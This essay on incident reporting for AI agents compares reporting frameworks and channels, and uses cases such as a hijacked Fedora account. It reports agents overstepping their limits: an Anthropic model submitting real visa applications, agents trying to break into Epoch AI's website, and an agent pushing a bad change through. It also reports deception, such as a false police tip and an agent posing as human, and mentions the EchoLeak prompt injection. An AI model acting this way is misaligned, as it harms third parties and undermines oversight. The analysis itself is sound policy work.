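Ezell and colleagues, writing in August 2025, wanted incident reports to help explain why an agent went wrong. They borrowed from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the pilot's mistake to the airline's supervision and management. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- System factors are the same every time the agent runs. They include its training, its standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
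- Contextual factors belong to the occasion, such as an unclear task, a tool with too much access or misleading information on a web page.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use the term without claiming that agents think as people do.

In the hotel case, the over-powerful token is a contextual factor. If the software firm that sold the agent did not include a check before bulk deletions, that would be a system factor. If the agent mistook everyone's bookings for the organiser's, it made an error of understanding. The connector can fix the token, the software firm can add the check, and the laboratory that developed the model can work on the misunderstanding.

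Investigators need more than the activity log to tell these causes apart. Ezell and colleagues want every report to give the exact version of the model and system, and settings that would help someone rerun the task. They also want developers to keep a history of changes to each version. For each tool, developers and the companies deploying the agent should record how the agent got access and what state the tool was in before, during and after its use. In the case of the 400 bookings, the tool's state is the list of bookings, so this record would come closest to measuring the damage. But the reservation service holds that list, and their framework places no duty on victims and gives them no role in checking the result.

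Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. They could suggest causes in all three groups from public information. Without the private logs, however, they could not determine whether Copilot had mistaken the commands hidden in the email for its user's or had recognised that they were not and followed them anyway. They acknowledged that no secure system existed for sharing such logs between organisations. Without regulation, use of the framework would also depend on companies adopting it voluntarily.

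### Seventeen fields from 23 experts

In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues published a longer list of things to record. Two editors compared agents with other AI systems and collected contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry, all of whom became co-authors. Each expert wrote about a specialty, and being an author did not mean endorsing every part, so the list does not show how many of the 23 would support any particular item.

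| Group | Fields | Use in the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and what it did (6) | Messages with the user; reasoning; origin of outside data; data read and changed; autonomy allowed; autonomy exercised | Shows the organiser's instruction, the deletions and whether the agent should have asked first |
| Its capabilities (7) | Trust boundaries; tools available; tools used; effects on the operating system; agent's identity; chain of delegation; authentication tokens | Shows which token the agent used and on whose behalf |
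| Its parts (4) | Planned arrangement of agents; agents actually involved; protocols; messages between agents | Shows whether another agent passed on the task |

Several fields come in pairs because an agent's design can differ from what happens in practice. For example, a company may require a person to approve each deletion, but the person may click "approve" without reading. The experts put more weight than Ezell and colleagues did on the agent's memory, on who delegated the task and on messages between agents, which were essential evidence in the review of OpenAI's agents.

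None of the 17 fields covers who suffered damage, how much they lost or whether anyone has told them. The experts were mainly concerned with attacks on agents, in which the operator is normally the victim and already knows. They suggest that their description of the agent could also be used for cases like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. That would work only if another form covered the damage.

### Where existing forms disagree

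In a July 2026 paper, Sidhu and colleagues compared reporting frameworks from the European Commission, the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. All three frameworks cover when the incident happened, what harm it did and how serious the harm was, but they differ on most of the details.

| Subject | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
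|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Product identifiers and software versions | How people used it, its autonomy and any other systems involved | Detailed technical documentation |
| The cause | A likely cause at first, the root cause in the final report | Detailed categories from the start | Detailed categories from the start |
| The harm | Mainly harm to users | Harm to many groups, including businesses | Also how often it occurs and whether anyone can remedy it |

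The Commission's focus on users is a poor fit for damage to other people's systems, because the reservation service never used the agent. The Commission's form also asks for an end date without saying what counts as the end. The organiser might enter the day it switched the agent off, even though the hotels would still be missing bookings a week later.

Sidhu and colleagues offer their own template as a starting point. It has separate counts for affected users and non-users, and a third party can file the report. But the fields for the model's name, version and intended use are marked with an asterisk, which usually means an answer is required, and they lack the "unknown" box provided for dates. Hugging Face could not have completed those fields on 16 July, a problem that adding the box would fix. The template also has no field for the dates of private notices.

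Reporting forms need to work for outsiders because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitoring tools, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Yet they found an explicit reporting channel in only six of the 11 AI companies' published safety policies they examined.

### Who would receive the reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the system for handling software flaws to AI, with a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that legally protect researchers, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to every company it affects. This system would suit a weakness found in several companies' models, but not the loss of the 400 bookings.

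The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information-sharing and analysis centre for AI. Banks and hospitals already have centres of this kind, through which members warn one another about attacks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from early November, still listed the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the current administration's term for advanced AI.)

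The government had meanwhile opened a more direct reporting route. In October, NIST, the NSA (the US signals-intelligence agency) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Three concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's limits.

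That definition covers events a security team might not count. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The model had gone outside its task, although it had not broken into anything and the department said its systems were never compromised.

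Hoefer also reports that a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. At the end of November, however, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report. Parnes (2026) objected in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection has some force. One practice in the guidance is about affected parties, but it is voluntary, so a victim cannot insist that a company follow it.

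AI companies also have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company discovers that its agents look for ways out of a common type of test environment, the others can check theirs the same day. But the members are large AI companies, so a small reservation service wouldn't be told unless a member contacted it.

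OffSeq's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) recorded an American proposal in September, and Axios reported the same month that the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents. If an agent from one country disrupted a power grid in the other, such a channel could keep the disruption from being mistaken for a deliberate attack. It would help ordinary victims only if an operator in the other country ignored them and their own government took up the case.

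### Fedora and the unknown operator

On 27 May 2026, the developer Adam Williamson wrote on Fedora's public mailing lists to a contributor who seemed to be running an AI agent through their account. The account had assigned itself dozens of bug reports, although it had no power to fix those bugs in Fedora. It had closed other reports too early, or with comments that more or less repeated what the reporter had written. It had also proposed an incorrect change to Anaconda, Fedora's installer, and kept answering objections until a maintainer gave in and accepted the change.

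Less than 90 minutes later, Williamson passed on the contributor's reply that someone had stolen his login details and that he was not behind the agent. The Anaconda developers reversed the account's changes the next day, then found that two of them had already gone out in a release two days before. One developer suggested withdrawing that release as a precaution. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, an article from the Linux news site LWN, adds that the account lost its group privileges and that several other projects had received changes from the agent and accepted some of them.

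The damage was modest, mostly wasted time and a disordered bug tracker, but Fedora had nobody to hold accountable for it. The operator was an unknown thief if the contributor was right that his password was stolen, or the contributor himself if he was mistaken or lying. Another developer wrote that the password was stolen "if we take them at their word", and the public discussion doesn't settle the matter. The evidence that an agent was involved at all came from the account's writing and activity.

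| Whom Fedora could contact | What they could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| The account's owner | Change the password, check his own devices | Identify a thief |
| Red Hat, which runs the bug tracker, and GitHub | Freeze the accounts, compare login times and addresses | Tell which model wrote the comments |
| The model's developer | Search stored transcripts for the comments | Help before anyone knows which developer to ask |
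| A coordinator such as CERT/CC | Take the question to all of these | Compel an answer |
| The police | Demand connection records | Treat every disordered bug tracker as urgent |

Fedora had one useful clue: the exact text of dozens of comments and the times they appeared. A coordinator could send a few of them to the main AI developers and ask each to search its stored outputs. A developer that found a match could contact its customer and tell the coordinator only that it had done so. The coordinator would have to ask quickly, because if a developer kept transcripts for 30 days, its record of a comment written on 27 May would be gone by 26 June. If the customer's agreement ruled out storage, there would be nothing to search.

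The search would also fail if someone ran the agent on their own computer with a freely downloaded model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent incident reporting partly because of such models. It notes that people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for agents by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. A channel that only large laboratories use would miss most of the people running these agents.

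In June, Fedora's developers debated whether to require contributors to confirm each login with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Some thought this was long overdue, while others said Fedora's tools weren't ready. One developer doubted that the bug tracker, which uses separate accounts, supported a second factor. The requirement would make a stolen password less useful, but it wouldn't show whether an account's rightful owner had connected the account to an agent.

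Williamson's message also named the contributor alongside an accusation that he denied the same day. Other maintainers urgently needed to check the account's work, and waiting for a private inquiry would have delayed them. Fedora could have alerted the maintainers without accusing the contributor by publishing the list of changes to check and saying that it did not yet know who had made them.

### Agent identifiers and privacy

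In Fedora's case, the only visible identity was the contributor's. The problem would have been smaller if the agent had carried an identifier, a label that an agent shows to the services it uses. Chan, Ezell and colleagues discussed such labels in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that regulators require more reliable ways of attributing actions to agents. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to distinguish an agent acting under a person's own login from one with a separate identity.

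Someone has to vouch for each label, because otherwise a dishonest operator could copy another operator's label. The company that supplies the agent could sign each label and keep a private record of the customer behind it. After losing the 400 bookings, the reservation service would find the label in its log and send it to a coordinator with the time of the deletions. The supplier would look up the label and forward the notice to the organiser. The reservation service would get an answer without learning the name of the supplier's customer.

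A permanent label would let websites track people. If a clinic, a trade union and a bookshop compared their logs, they could see that the same person's agent had visited all three. The supplier could prevent this by giving the agent a different label for each service and changing each label every week.

This protects people from the websites, but not from the supplier, which could still connect all the labels. A thief who broke into the supplier's records, or a government that demanded them, could find out whose agent had been reading about an illness. The supplier should therefore look up whose agent a label belongs to only when a report includes matching log entries, and should delete its records after a fixed time.

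It is hard to decide how long to keep labels, because victims and operators often discover damage late. Anthropic found its January incident about seven months afterwards. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EU law requires operators to keep certain AI logs for at least six months, and that this may be too short for an attack that develops slowly. It would also have been too short for the January incident. Keeping every label for a year would have covered that incident, but it would also have created a year's record of what millions of law-abiding people's agents had visited. A reasonable compromise would be to keep labels for a year only for actions that change or delete other people's data.

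Labels work best for accidents by honest operators, such as the conference organiser. A thief would remove the label, and someone running a downloaded model may have no supplier to sign a label. AISI's agent created an account and posed as a human reviewer, so a service should not treat a missing label as evidence that a visitor is human.

### False reports

A channel open to strangers will receive incorrect reports, and AI agents can send those too. Hoefer recounts that another Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained about the delay of roughly two months, during which they could not have known that an AI wrote the tip.

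Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) described two new hotlines through which AI agents can report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. An agent might well see something that no person is watching, as when hundreds of OpenAI's agents used their message board to plan an attack. But because real damage is rare, most reports could be false even if agents seldom make mistakes. Suppose agents observe 100,000 exchanges, ten of which cause damage. If they report nine of those ten and wrongly report 0.5% of the harmless ones, the hotline receives nine true reports and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the reports are true.

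People can also file false reports to harm a competitor or to extract information. Pustozerova and colleagues warn about Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. Suppose a regulator includes a category in its annual statistics only if it has received at least five reports of that kind. A rival of the connector files four invented reports of deleted bookings. If the category then appears, the rival knows that somebody else has filed a real one, and can easily guess who if the connector has few competitors. The regulator could prevent this by counting only reports it has checked.

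The experts also fear that attackers who know the reporting rules will design attacks that leave no trace in the required fields. Someone could also hide confidential data in a long report, or trick an AI model that processes reports into releasing it. Collecting more evidence makes these leaks worse, which is another reason to keep the first report short and leave the logs with whoever holds them until an investigator asks for them.

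A channel can limit the harm by requiring less evidence to contact an operator than to name it publicly. It should pass a plausible report to the accused operator quickly and privately. If the report is false, the operator loses an hour searching its records. The channel should publish the operator's name only after evidence from a second party, such as the connector's server log, matches the report. With such a channel, the accused contributor in Fedora's case could have replied before anyone else read the accusation.

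Honest reporters also need protection. GovAI recommends trying out legal safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the EU's aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details and avoid punishing reporters. That protection shouldn't cover anyone who knowingly invents an incident.

### Four channels compared

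A public registry, a confidential coordinator, a regulator and an exchange among companies would each handle the 400 bookings differently.

| | Public registry | Confidential coordinator | Regulator | Industry exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed to victims | Slow; entries usually follow publication | Hours or days, if it can find the right person | Uncertain; its main task is to supervise companies | Fast for members, none for others |
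| Power to obtain evidence | None | Only with consent | Strong; it can demand records and impose fines | Whatever members agree to share |
| Protection of identity | Weak once a source names the victim | Strong | Strong, unless its summaries give clues | Good towards the public, weaker towards competitors |
| Public checkability | Best; readers can open the sources | Limited to what the coordinator confirms | Limited to what it chooses to publish | Almost none |
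| Resistance to false reports | Moderate; editors read sources but not logs | Good if both sides show their logs | Best; it can compare records and punish lies | Moderate; members know one another but share interests |
| Cost to small operators | Low | Low if the service is free | High if they need a lawyer | High or impossible if they cannot join |

The reservation service should call the coordinator in the first week, when speed matters most. If the organiser then refuses to hand over its transcript, only a regulator can force it to. A registry becomes useful later, when hotels or researchers want to find the case. An industry exchange could warn other connectors about the token, but an operator should never report only there, because the exchange's members share an interest in keeping embarrassing incidents quiet.

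The work that reporting requires of small operators deserves more attention than it gets in proposals written with large laboratories in mind. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes someone who asked an AI assistant to book a gym class in August. The assistant booked classes several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Operators would not fill in 17 technical fields to report that, and they should not have to. Their first notice could cover only what happened, when, through which account, whether it has stopped and how to reach them. The coordinator could request the rest if the damage justified it.

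Two small organisations have reported an incident without a formal channel. In October, Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task, and the agents tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research group. Both organisations published accounts on the same day in November. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that each was more disciplined because it knew the other would publish. This is a good incentive, and the second account provides corroboration that a lone report lacks. But the approach works only when the victim has noticed the event and is willing to identify itself. Epoch was willing to do so, unlike Anthropic's unnamed victims.

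### The case for extending existing systems

Official US policy favours adding AI to the systems that already handle security incidents. The AI Action Plan calls for building AI into "existing incident response doctrine", as quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from a NIST workshop in May. The workshop drew more than 400 people, and NIST afterwards listed an update of its general incident response guide among the next steps.

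The best argument for this approach is that victims often don't know that an AI agent is involved. Fedora's developers inferred it from odd comments, and the organisations in Anthropic's tests had noticed nothing. If a channel accepts only AI incidents, a victim has to establish that an AI agent was responsible before it can ask for help. A company that finds 400 records missing should be able to report the loss to the body it would call about any other intrusion, and that body should work out whether a person, a faulty script or an agent caused it.

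Existing bodies also have the staff, contacts and reputation to reach people they have never dealt with, as CERT/CC already does for software flaws. A separate channel would give the reservation service another form to fill in when it may already have to notify a data-protection authority. It could also split the evidence, with the victim reporting to one body and the operator to another, so that nobody combines the two reports.

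If existing security bodies simply added "AI agent" to a menu of causes, two serious problems would remain. These bodies look mainly for flaws and attackers, but the agent that applied for visas exploited no flaw and had no attacker behind it. They are also used to serving the organisations that make and run technology. Even NIST's plans to clarify responsibilities mention developers, deployers and users, but not outsiders such as the hotels.

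Existing coordinators such as CERT/CC can close the gaps in reporting without the creation of a new institution. A coordinator would need to accept reports of damage even when there was no break-in or the operator is unknown. It would have to give each event a number, look for victims who have not come forward, and have named contacts at AI developers and large platforms who can search their records within days. This work would require more funding. If an operator refused to cooperate, the coordinator could pass the event number and the evidence to a regulator, with the victim's consent.

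A new body would be worth creating if existing ones refused to handle reports of damage by AI agents, or if there were so many that they crowded out reports of ordinary flaws. Neither has happened yet. Starting with an existing coordinator would also show how many victims come forward, which nobody can estimate from the reports operators choose to publish.
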